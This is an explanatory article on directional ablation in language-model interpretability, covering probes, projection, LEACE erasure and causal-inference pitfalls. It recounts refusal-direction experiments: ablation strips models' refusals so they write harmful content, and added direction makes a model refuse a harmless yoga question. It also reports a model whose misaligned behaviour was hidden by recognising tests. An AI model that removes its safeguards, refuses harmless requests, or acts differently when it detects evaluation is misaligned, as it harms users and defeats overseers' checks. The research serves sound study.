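# Does Ablating a Direction Show What a Language Model Causally Uses?

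## Directions, directional ablation and what is concluded from it

Directional ablation is an experiment on the internal state of a language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A researcher finds a pattern in the model's internal numbers that correlates with a concept, such as whether a request is harmful, then deletes that pattern while the model is running and checks whether its behavior changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. It needs no retraining and only one line of algebra, and researchers rely on it to tell which internal signals a model actually uses.

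### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and uses vectors with 4,096 entries. Every layer has an attention part, which carries information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives.

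Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any layer, it is the token's original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token. Attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, so only the final position has access to the whole prompt, and researchers often take their measurements there.

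What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a layer near the top can read what a layer near the bottom wrote. The stream also has no preferred axes. Rotating the whole space, and rotating the matrices that read from it and write to it in the same way, would not change the model's behavior. So there is no particular reason to expect a concept to occupy only one of the 4,096 entries. It may well lie along a direction that involves all of them.

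### Directions and how to find them

A direction is a unit vector *r* in this space. An activation *x* is the residual stream's value at one layer and one position, and its component along *r* is the dot product *r*·*x*. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) refers to a large body of evidence that language models represent features in this linear way. For example, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave Meta's LLaMA-2 models short statements on topics such as which country a city is in and which of two numbers is larger. In the bigger models, the activations for true and false statements separated clearly along a few axes.

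Researchers usually find such a direction with a probe, a simple classifier trained on stored activations to predict the concept. A linear probe learns one weight per entry of the activation, and its weights, scaled to length one, are a direction. The other common method requires no training. Researchers subtract the average activation over the false statements from the average over the true ones to get the difference-in-means direction. If the averages in a two-dimensional toy model were (4, 2) for true and (1, −2) for false, the difference would be (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8).

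The two methods often give nearly the same direction. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction separating positive from negative words in the first layer of GPT-2 small, and the probe and the difference in means gave vectors with a cosine similarity of 99%. Marks and Tegmark explain that the methods can disagree when a second feature varies across the statements and its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. A logistic regression probe then tilts away from the truth direction, because tilting reduces the interference and separates the classes better, while the difference in means does not tilt. In their tests, the difference in means classified about as well as the probe and had more influence on the model's output when they intervened along it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group,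 has since argued on theoretical grounds that edits along the difference in means are the best choice in the worst case, which helps explain why so many ablation studies start from it.

An accurate probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) explains that the researcher trains the probe after the model and for a different task, so the probe's accuracy describes the activations and tells us nothing directly about the model's predictions. The review discusses an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built training data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help the model with its task. Probes could still learn to read the property from the model. To show that a model uses a property, one has to change something and see whether the model's predictions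 change.

### The projection

Directional ablation changes the activation by subtracting its component along *r*:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

With *r* = (0.6, 0.8) again and *x* = (4, 2), the component of *x* along *r* is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. Subtracting 4*r* = (2.4, 3.2) from *x* leaves x′ = (1.6, −1.2), whose component along *r* is 0.96 − 0.96 = 0. Both entries of the vector have changed and neither is zero, but their sum weighted by the entries of *r* is now zero.

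A different activation, (2.2, −0.4), has a component of 1 along *r*, and the projection sends it to (1.6, −1.2) as well. The two activations differed only along *r*, and the projection deletes that difference, so no later part of the model can respond to them differently. Steering instead adds or subtracts a fixed multiple of *r*, which preserves the difference. Subtracting 4*r* changes the first activation's component from 4 to 0 and the second's from 1 to −3, so they still differ by 3.

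A direction that is projected out at only one layer can return at a later one. Suppose a researcher ablates at layer 10 only, leaving (1.6, −1.2), and layer 11 then adds (1.2, 1.6) to the stream. The sum is (2.8, 0.4), which again has a component along *r*, of size 2. Layer 11 might do this because it recomputes the concept from other information in the stream or from other token positions. To prevent this, researchers repeat the projection at every layer and every position, so that the input to each later layer has no component along *r*. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gives this reason for taking a direction from layer 40 of an 80-layer model and projecting it out at all 80.

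*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) ablates one layer per run, each with its own fitted direction, to find where the behaviour depends on it, whereas ablation everywhere tests whether the behaviour can do without the direction. A null result from a single layer is therefore weak evidence about the whole network. Ablation everywhere also has a drawback, because a vector that tracks a concept at layer 40 may not track it at layer 5, but the projection removes the vector at both layers.

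### From amnesic probing to the refusal direction

Researchers were deleting concepts from language models to find out whether the models needed them before today's chatbots existed. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this method to BERT, an earlier transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides of them. They reasoned that if a model uses a property for a task, removing the property should hurt performance on the task, and that if removing it has little effect, the property is not a significant factor in how the model does the task.

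For the deletion they borrowed iterative nullspace projection, a procedure from *Null It Out* (2020), whose purpose was to hide protected attributes such as gender from later classifiers. It trains a linear probe, projects out what the probe found, trains a new probe on the remainder, and carries on until no probe does better than guessing. (How much that really erases is a separate dispute.)

Probes could read all six grammatical properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, but deleting them had very different effects. Deleting coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. When the information about where phrases begin was deleted, accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Yet a probe had read that information with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing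 the more common answer. Elazar and colleagues concluded that part of speech is important for word prediction and that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries at that stage, though they allowed that an earlier layer might.

They also found that later layers can recover a removed property. When they removed part-of-speech information at one of the first seven layers and trained new probes on the layers above, with the words visible in the input, accuracy fell by only about 6 to 13 points. It fell by 17 to 46 points when they removed the information at a higher layer.

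Removing part of speech took out 264 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing phrase beginnings took out 36. The move to a single direction came partly from work on gender bias in word vectors. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection along the difference in means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative procedure, and disturbed the rest of the space less. A year later, Tigges and colleagues used the term "directional ablation" for a test on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They took film reviews that the model classified correctly and projected a sentiment direction out of every token at every layer. Accuracy dropped from 100% to 62%, while ablating random directions changed it by less than 1%. Ablating the sentiment direction only at commas still lowered accuracy by 18 points, so a good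 part of the signal was at punctuation, which has no sentiment of its own.

The standard positive case is about refusal, where chat models decline harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a difference-in-means direction between harmful and harmless instructions and intervened on it in two ways.

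In the ablation experiment, Arditi and colleagues gave the models 100 harmful instructions. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of them. When the researchers projected out the direction at every layer and token position, the models refused less often and gave unsafe answers. Llama 3 8B, for example, wrote a defamatory article claiming that a US president was addicted to heroin, which it had refused to do before ablation. The addition experiment used 100 harmless instructions, which the models normally answer. When the researchers added the difference vector to the residual stream at one layer and all token positions, the models began to refuse. Gemma 7B would not list the health benefits of yoga because, according to its response, yoga can be dangerous.

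They scored the answers in two ways. One was to check for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which is a crude test because a model can avoid the phrases and still produce nonsense. The other was to use a separate classifier to judge whether the answer was harmful. The ablated models stopped using the stock phrases and produced harmful text.

Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". Ablation supports "necessary", since the behaviour mostly fails without the direction, and addition supports "sufficient", since supplying the direction produces the behaviour. This is strong evidence for a causal claim, because both removing and adding the direction changed the behaviour as the claim implies, in 13 models from five families. But Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and say that the meaning of the direction remains unclear,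 and it could stand for "harm" or "danger" as easily as for refusal. The result also doesn't rule out other directions that could do the same job, and later researchers did find several refusal directions.

### What researchers conclude from the result

By 2026 many papers were using the same method. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) ablates a direction for the language the model is working in. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) does the same for moral concepts, but calls its checks preliminary because they lack a random-direction control. Jalal-Kamali studies Llama 3.3 70B, which often answers a mildly awkward request with a clarifying question. Adding the relevant direction raised the rate of such replies on 50 test prompts from 40% to 86%. Projecting it out cut their number from 21 to 9, and from 23 to 5 when the training and test prompts were swapped.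 Projecting out a random direction instead left 19 and 23. Jalal-Kamali concludes that the direction accounts for most of the behaviour, but not all of it.

Ablating a direction can also have little effect. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) projected a preference direction out of every token in Google's Gemma 3 27B and asked the model again which of two options it preferred. Its choices barely changed, even when the ablation was at the layer where steering along the direction had the greatest effect. The paper's simplest explanation is that the computation is spread over enough other directions that the model can do without this one. It also allows that removing one direction out of 5,376 dimensions may be too small a change to notice. It does not conclude that the model ignores the direction.

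That caution is not standard. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) describes single-direction ablation as a default step in probing pipelines. By Jiang's account, people conclude that the model uses a direction if removing it lowers performance a lot, and that it does not if performance hardly changes. Jiang argues that neither inference holds.

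## What “the model causally uses this direction” can mean

Part of the trouble Jiang describes comes from the ambiguity of the word "uses". Suppose a model refuses harmful requests, and a direction *r* in the model tracks whether a request is harmful. Someone who says the model uses *r* could mean any of the following.

| Claim | How to test it | What ablating *r* contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Readability: a probe can read harmfulness from the activations | Train a probe | Nothing |
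| Influence: changing the component along *r* changes refusal | Ablate *r* or steer along it | A change in refusal supports the claim, but no change leaves it open |
| Necessity: refusal fails without *r* | Ablate *r* | A direct test, for the prompts tried |
| Mediation: *r* carries the effect of the request on refusal in ordinary operation | Give a harmless request the component along *r* that a harmful one has, and the reverse | Indirect evidence |
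| Need for the variable: the model cannot refuse correctly without information about harmfulness, in whatever format | Remove that information everywhere | Evidence only if no other copy survives |

Mediation, which is what most people mean by a mechanism, can't be inferred from showing each step separately. Even if harmful requests raise the component along *r*, and raising that component makes the model refuse, it doesn't follow that harmful requests cause refusal by way of *r*. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives a counterexample from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. But the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved, so the hiker's survival does not depend on the boulder. Mueller expects dependence to fail across steps like these in most neural networks.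 In the refusal example, a harmful request might raise the component too little to change the model's decision, while the researcher's intervention raises it much more.

### A direction and the variable it encodes

Researchers confuse the direction *r* with the variable harmfulness because they name directions after variables. Let *v* be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and suppose the model writes *v* along two directions at right angles, *r* and *s*, so that the relevant part of the activation is *vr* + *vs*. Projecting out *r* leaves *vs*, which still encodes harmfulness. If later layers can read either copy, refusal will not change, and it would be wrong to conclude that the model doesn't use harmfulness in producing refusals.

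Ablation can also lead us to wrongly attribute an effect to *v*. If the component along *r* is *v* + *w*, where *w* tracks whether the request is rude, ablation deletes the sum, and a drop in refusal may be due to *w*.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses two problems. A concept may occupy several dimensions, in which case probes trained on different datasets will find different directions, each capturing only part of the concept. The name given to a direction also depends on the examples used to find it. If all the honest examples in a dataset are also formal, the data can't show whether the direction tracks honesty or formality.

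Elazar and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model uses a variable, because they kept removing directions until no linear probe could detect the variable. But their conclusion that BERT does not use phrase boundaries covers only information about them encoded in a form that a linear probe can detect.

### Removing a cause and supplying it

What we can learn about a direction by ablating it also depends on how its effect combines with the rest of the model. Suppose a behaviour depends on two internal signals, A and B, each either present (1) or absent (0).

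| A | B | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both signals are present and a researcher removes A, the behaviour stops under AND but continues under OR. If neither is present and the researcher supplies A, the behaviour starts under OR but not under AND. So a researcher who only removes signals, one at a time, will miss both causes under OR, and one who only supplies them, one at a time, will miss both under AND.

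Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use these gates to explain a related method. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt and overwrites some of its activations with values saved from a run on another. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is a slightly different version that does not. Patching can test for necessity or sufficiency, and neither implies the other. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run ("noising") tests whether the original activations are necessary to maintain the behaviour. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether they are sufficient to restore it.

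Their made-up example is a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head, one of a layer's parallel attention units, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Noising the head, the neuron or the words breaks the completion, so noising finds the whole circuit. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head's output without "Peace" doesn't restore the completion.

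Under AND, copying an activation from one run to another may leave the output unchanged even when that activation holds half of what the answer requires. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, overlooks this possibility. It describes copying an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" to a run on "The Colosseum is in", and says that if the output is unchanged, the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere".

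Arditi and colleagues' two refusal experiments rule out different things. Directional ablation removes a signal, and their ablation result means that the remaining signals were mostly not enough to sustain refusal. Adding the direction roughly supplies the signal, and their addition result means that refusal did not also depend on another signal that only harmful requests produce.

### Overdetermination and preemption

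Philosophers knew about the problem with OR, which they call overdetermination, long before anyone ablated a language model. In David Lewis's account of causation, an event depends on a cause if it would have happened with the cause but not without it. Mueller argues that interpretability researchers take this account for granted and so miss the same cases it does. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment, each hard enough to shatter it. The bottle would still have broken if either one of them hadn't thrown, so under Lewis's account the breaking depends on neither throw.

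In preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later if hers hadn't. Similarly, a language model can have a backup component that does little until the main one fails. Mueller writes that single ablations would find the main component and miss the backup. If the backup were perfect, they would miss both, because the output would not change. But Heimersheim and Nanda point out that backups usually compensate only partly (for about 70% of the loss in one study), so ablation tends to still detect the main component.

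Preemption is the clearest case of the difference between mediation and necessity, since a direction can carry the whole effect in ordinary operation and still be unnecessary for it. One solution from the theory of causation is to hold other variables at their actual values and then test for dependence. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) illustrates this with a woman who is denied a loan because of her gender, but who would otherwise have been denied because of her credit score. If only her gender were different, she would fail the credit check instead. With the outcome of the credit check held at its actual value, changing her gender gets her the loan. The equivalent in a transformer is to ablate the direction while holding later components at their values from the ordinary run, so that no backup can take over. This doesn't help with overdetermination,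 where the second cause is already active and the researcher has to remove both.

In 2024, Mueller wrote that nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of similar components usually add up, so each one's contribution can still be measured. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, have since looked for AND and OR gates in GPT-2 small. In one of their tasks, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They classified a connection between components as AND if only noising found it, as OR if only denoising found it, and as additive if both did.

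Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one OR connection did very little. The OR result follows partly from how connections are classified, because a connection counts as OR when noising fails to detect it. The functions of the connected components are more informative. The OR connections into a component came almost exclusively from components with the same function, as one would expect of backups, while AND connections usually joined different functions. The additive connections contributed most to the output, which fits Mueller's view that effects are usually additive.

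These results are about components such as attention heads, and Mueller leaves open how far the argument applies to projecting out a concept. Projection does deal with one kind of redundancy, because if two heads both write along *r*, ablating *r* in the residual stream removes both contributions at once. But it does not remove a copy along a direction at right angles to *r*.

A researcher who removes A and B one at a time never sees what happens when both are absent. In every other case A OR B equals 1, just like a behaviour that depends on neither signal. More generally, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) prove in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that an experiment cannot distinguish two hypotheses about a mechanism if they agree on every internal state it reaches. For idealised linear connections and hypotheses with terms up to the third degree, patching one site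 at a time cannot detect 30% of the dimensions of the hypothesis space with two sites, or 71% with five. In practice, the interactions it misses may be small. When Kadu and colleagues changed one head in GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary-and-John task, the effect of a later head changed by 2.6% of its typical size in the median run.

### When two paths cancel

An ablation can change nothing even when there is no backup. Researchers who infer causes from data usually assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only where the structure of the causal graph makes them so. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) sums this up as "no causation without correlation". (In work on circuits, "faithfulness" instead means how closely a circuit reproduces the model's output.) Anyone who takes a null ablation as proof that the model does not use a direction makes the same kind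 of assumption, that without dependence there is no causal path.

Suppose a signal A adds 3 to the model's score for refusing. It also switches on a component C, which subtracts 3:

score = 3A − 3C, where C = A

With A = 1, the score is 3 − 3 = 0. If a researcher removes A, C also falls to 0, and the score is 0 − 0 = 0. The ablation has no effect, although A acts on the score along two strong paths. If the researcher instead removes A and holds C at 1, the score drops to −3. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives the general form of this example. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) gives a medical version from 1976. Birth control pills can raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is another cause of thrombosis. If the two effects were equally large, taking the pill would not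 change the overall risk.

Intervening helps if one of the cancelling influences comes from a common cause, because setting a variable by hand cuts its link to that cause. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) gives an example where two variables have zero covariance, but setting the first shifts the second. Intervening doesn't help when both paths start at A, because removing A changes both.

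Opposing effects can hide a causal dependence without cancelling exactly, and their cancellation need not be a coincidence. This weakens the usual defence of faithfulness, which is that exact cancellation would be very unlikely. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) explains that the covariance measured in a finite sample differs from the true covariance, so a weak dependence can be mistaken for none. An ablation on 100 prompts has the same problem. Cancellation can also be systematic, as when a thermostat makes indoor temperature nearly independent of the weather by counteracting the weather's effect. Language models do contain opposing paths. Heimersheim and Nanda mention attention heads that consistently lower performance on a task, so that noising them improves it.

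### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state exactly which causal quantity a claim is about and check that the experiment can determine it. They use Judea Pearl's three-level hierarchy: association (does A correlate with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (for this input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. For example, a probe can show that refusal is decodable from a layer, but researchers need an intervention to show that changing the layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. The intervention does not show that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). Joshi and colleagues list inferring "necessary" from an ablation as one of six common overclaims.

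They also had language models compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About 53.5% of the claims were worded more strongly than the method supports, or 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count. These figures are rough because the seven models that repeated the ratings agreed only moderately, and "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how readers could interpret the wording, and that the findings themselves may well be right.

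*Position*'s distinction between interventions and counterfactuals is harder to defend for ablations. The paper argues that necessity on a particular prompt is a counterfactual claim, and that supporting it requires a model of what stays fixed. But a network, unlike a patient in a drug trial, can process the same prompt twice with nothing different except the ablation. Mueller, who co-wrote *Position*, wrote in 2024 that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks because researchers have complete control over the computation. A second run shows whether refusal on that prompt depended on the component along *r*, given that later layers were free to respond, but it does not show that *r* represents harmfulness.

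Others doubt that finding the natural mechanism matters so much. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose judging research by measurable success on tasks that stand in for the real goal. They think the field's useful results so far came from "highly-incomplete but useful understanding". Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The intervention exposed behaviour the tests had missed, and it would have been just as useful to the auditors if the model did not itself use that vector to represent being in a test.

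Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail elsewhere. They mention steering vectors that become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, and model edits that stop working when someone rephrases the prompt. Nanda and colleagues similarly warn that a lie detector which catches only explicit admissions could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

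Both sides want interventions that generalise, but they disagree about whether to check this by testing more widely or by working out the causal structure first. The pragmatic reply seems right for someone who just wants to change a model's behaviour, as long as they test the intervention on new prompts. But it doesn't help with a null result. If ablating a direction changes nothing, there is no useful intervention, so the conclusion that "the model does not use this direction" is useful only if it is correct about the mechanism.

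## Whether the projection removes the information

Testing whether a model depends on a variable requires making the variable unavailable to it, and deleting a direction may not do that. One way to check is the refit test, which trains a new probe on the ablated activations. If the new probe predicts the variable as accurately as the old one did, the variable is still in the activations, and the ablation has removed only one way of reading it.

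Jiang gives a two-number version of the earlier example of a variable stored twice. Let *y* be 0 or 1 and *h* = (*y*, *y*), and suppose the probe uses only the first entry. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves *h*′ = (0, *y*). The old probe now gets 0 for every input and can't tell the classes apart, but a new probe can read *y* from the second entry without error. The model fails at its task if the later layers read the first entry, but its output stays the same if they read only the second. The activation still contains *y* in both cases, so neither outcome shows whether the model needs *y*.

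Training fits a new probe to the ablated activations, but the later layers keep their original weights. So a model can fail even though the information is still in the activations, because it is no longer in the directions those layers read.

### One direction in small networks

Jiang trained small networks on three tasks in which the right answer can change with every token. In the parity task, the network reads a string of 0s and 1s and predicts at each position whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In the permutation task, each token either swaps two of three objects or rotates all three, and the network predicts which of the six arrangements results. In the bracket task, it predicts how deeply the current position is nested, from 0 to 10. Jiang used five architectures: a transformer, two older recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU), and Mamba and Mamba-2, which carry a running state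 from token to token instead of using attention. Each network had four layers and vectors with 128 entries. Jiang trained each architecture four times on each task, for a total of 60 networks.

In 58 of the 60 networks, a new probe trained after deleting the original probe's direction had an accuracy within 0.02 of the original. For the transformer on the bracket task, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion. The two exceptions were Mamba networks trained on parity, and accuracy changed much in only one of them. When a task has more than two answers, a probe has several weight vectors, and deleting all of them still left the variable readable.

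On parity and permutations, the variable is the answer that Jiang trained the networks to give, and in most cases the ablation was at the last layer, just before the output. The networks must have had the answer there in some form. Yet deleting the one direction lowered their own accuracy by only 0 to 4.9%, so the usual reasoning leads to the false conclusion that they do not use the variable. (An appendix gives larger drops on parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the size of the single-direction effect is uncertain.) On the bracket task, deleting the direction lowered accuracy by close to a third, although a new probe could still read the variable perfectly.

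Jiang also found a more mundane reason for null results. Before training a probe, researchers often rescale the entries of the activations to vary equally. Converting the probe's weights back to the original scale divides each weight by its entry's original spread, which inflates the weights on entries that hardly vary. In a pretrained Mamba model that Jiang fine-tuned on parity, the activations varied no more along the resulting direction than along a random one. Deleting that direction lowered the model's accuracy by 0.02%, but it also barely changed the activations, so it didn't test what the model uses.

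### Deleting directions until no probe works

If removing one direction isn't enough, a researcher can remove more with iterative nullspace projection, the procedure from *Null It Out* that the BERT experiments used. In the two-number example, the first round deletes the first entry and the second round deletes the second. A third probe then does no better than chance, so the procedure stops. Each new probe's weights are at right angles to all the earlier ones, because nothing along those directions remains, so the researcher can combine the rounds into one projection that removes all the collected directions.

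The list of directions can get long, and deleting many directions can harm a network whatever they encode. Jiang therefore compared each result with a matched random subspace, meaning the same number of random directions deleted at the same layer. The size of the damage is the share of the network's above-chance accuracy that it loses:

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

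A network that falls from 100% to 55% on parity, where chance is 50%, has a relative drop of 45/50 = 0.9. These are some of Jiang's averages over four runs:

| Task and network | Directions deleted | Accuracy of a new probe (chance) | Relative drop | Drop with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 (0.5) | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.859 (0.5) | 0.965 | 0.000 |
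| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.512 (0.5) | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Permutations, transformer | 96 | 0.194 (0.167) | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 0.314 (0.091) | 0.932 | 0.586 |

On parity and permutations, the relative drop was between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, so networks that had seemed not to use the variable lost most of their ability. Removing random subspaces never caused a drop of more than 0.039.

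This is good evidence that the networks depend on the deleted directions. It is less clear whether they depend on the variable, because Jiang stopped at 100 directions, and seven of the ten combinations reached that limit before the probe fell to chance. After the deletions, a new probe could still read parity from the LSTM with 86% accuracy, even though the LSTM had lost nearly all its performance. By Jiang's own standard, that drop doesn't show that the LSTM needs parity, because most of the parity information was still readable. The Mamba-2 result is much clearer.

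On the bracket task, deleting 100 random directions out of 128 also did serious damage, so Jiang compared the networks after 32 deletions instead. The transformer then lost 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random directions. The evidence for the LSTM is weaker, since it lost 0.57, compared with 0.28 for random directions.

In one of the four Mamba networks trained on parity, 23 deletions brought a new probe down to 0.514, about chance, but the network lost no accuracy. So it could still solve the task although no linear probe could read the answer at that layer. This is odd because the layer was the last of four, which left little computation to decode the answer from another format. This was a single run, and Jiang doesn't generalize from it to Mamba.

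Jiang repeated the experiment on two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on the tasks. Their vectors have 768 entries, and Jiang allowed up to 256 deletions. On parity, Pythia lost 0.71 and Mamba lost 0.89, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 when Jiang deleted random subspaces. But the results varied widely between runs, and across both tasks the probe reached chance in only 4 of 16 runs. Jiang regards the drops as a lower bound on the drops that complete erasure would cause. Even these models are hundreds of times smaller than the largest chat model in the refusal experiments, so it's unclear how many deletions a model of that size would need.

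### What it takes to defeat every linear probe

Deleting directions one by one is unnecessary. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because replacing each activation with its class mean never raises a linear classifier's expected loss. If the means are equal, this replacement gives the classifier the same input every time, so it can do no better than a constant guess.

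For a variable with two values, projecting out the difference-in-means direction makes the two means equal, so one projection is enough. In the two-number example, the difference in means is (1, 1), and projecting it out turns both (1, 1) and (0, 0) into (0, 0). This helps explain why *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* found that one such projection worked as well as 35 rounds. It also means that Jiang's result applies only to directions taken from a probe's weights. The refusal direction is a difference in means, so projecting it out should defeat a new linear probe at the layer and on the kind of prompts the direction came from.

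The guarantee doesn't apply to other layers, where the difference in means may point in a different direction. Computing a separate projection for each layer of the intact model isn't enough either, because erasing something at one layer changes the activations at the next. Belrose and colleagues therefore go through the layers in order, fitting each projection to activations that the earlier projections have already changed. A researcher who projects a single direction out of every layer should run the refit test at every layer.

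Even when two classes have equal means, a linear score can still predict the class better than chance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about a measure based on ranking. Suppose the scores in one class are −1, −1 and 2, and in the other 1, 1 and −2. Both average 0, but guessing the second class whenever the score is positive is right four times out of six. The theorem is about average loss, so a probe's accuracy can stay above chance without contradicting it.

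LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the method that equalises the means while changing the activations as little as possible:

*x*′ = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the mean activation. The matrix *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, *P* picks out the part that correlates with the variable, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from *x*.

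An example shows why the rescaling matters. Suppose the activation is (*y* + *u*, *u*), where *y* is the variable to erase and *u* is an unrelated variable with mean 0. The difference in means is (1, 0), so ordinary projection removes both *y* and *u* from the first entry, leaving (0, *u*). LEACE uses the second entry to work out how much of the first is due to *u*, and leaves (*u*, *u*) plus a constant. According to *MidSteer* (2026), the two methods give the same result when the activations have mean 0, equal variance in every direction and no correlations between entries. Otherwise ordinary projection can change the activations more than erasure requires.

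### The same concept with different erasers

The choice of erasure method greatly affects the BERT results. Elazar and colleagues found that deleting grammatical relations, such as subject and object, cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 7%. But this meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing 738 random directions cut accuracy to 12%. The comparison was more informative for named entities, where removing 133 directions lowered accuracy to 83%, compared with 93% for 133 random ones. How well a probe could predict a property did not correlate significantly with how much removing that property lowered word-prediction accuracy.

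A further test supplied the true labels again after the deletion and retrained the later layers. If the deletion had removed only the property, this should restore performance. It did for coarse part of speech, where accuracy rose to 97%. For grammatical relations accuracy reached only 74%, so the deletion had removed other information too.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments. With iterative nullspace projection, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property for two of the three properties, so there was no evidence that BERT used either. They then tried LEACE and mean projection, which projects out one difference in means per class. With both methods, removing the property always did more damage than removing random directions.

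The effect was also smaller in the repeat. In the original study, removing coarse part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points. In the repeat, it lowered accuracy by 21 points with the same method, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE, even though LEACE left a new probe less accurate than always guessing the most common class. So BERT does use linearly readable part of speech, but most of the original drop probably came from removing other information.

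Belrose and colleagues found the same problem in larger models. They erased part of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B and measured prediction error as the number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of text. LEACE raised the error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits, while random erasure left it at 0.69. Another method that, like LEACE, equalises the means raised it to 3.24. Both methods prevent linear probes from recovering part of speech, and both raise the error more than random erasure does, so a researcher who used only the second method would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech.

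### Deleting correlated features

A probe can also pick up features that merely correlate with the variable, and then the ablation removes those too. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when the variable's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. The standard training objective favors the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. If a correlated feature separates the examples closest to the boundary, giving it some weight widens that gap.

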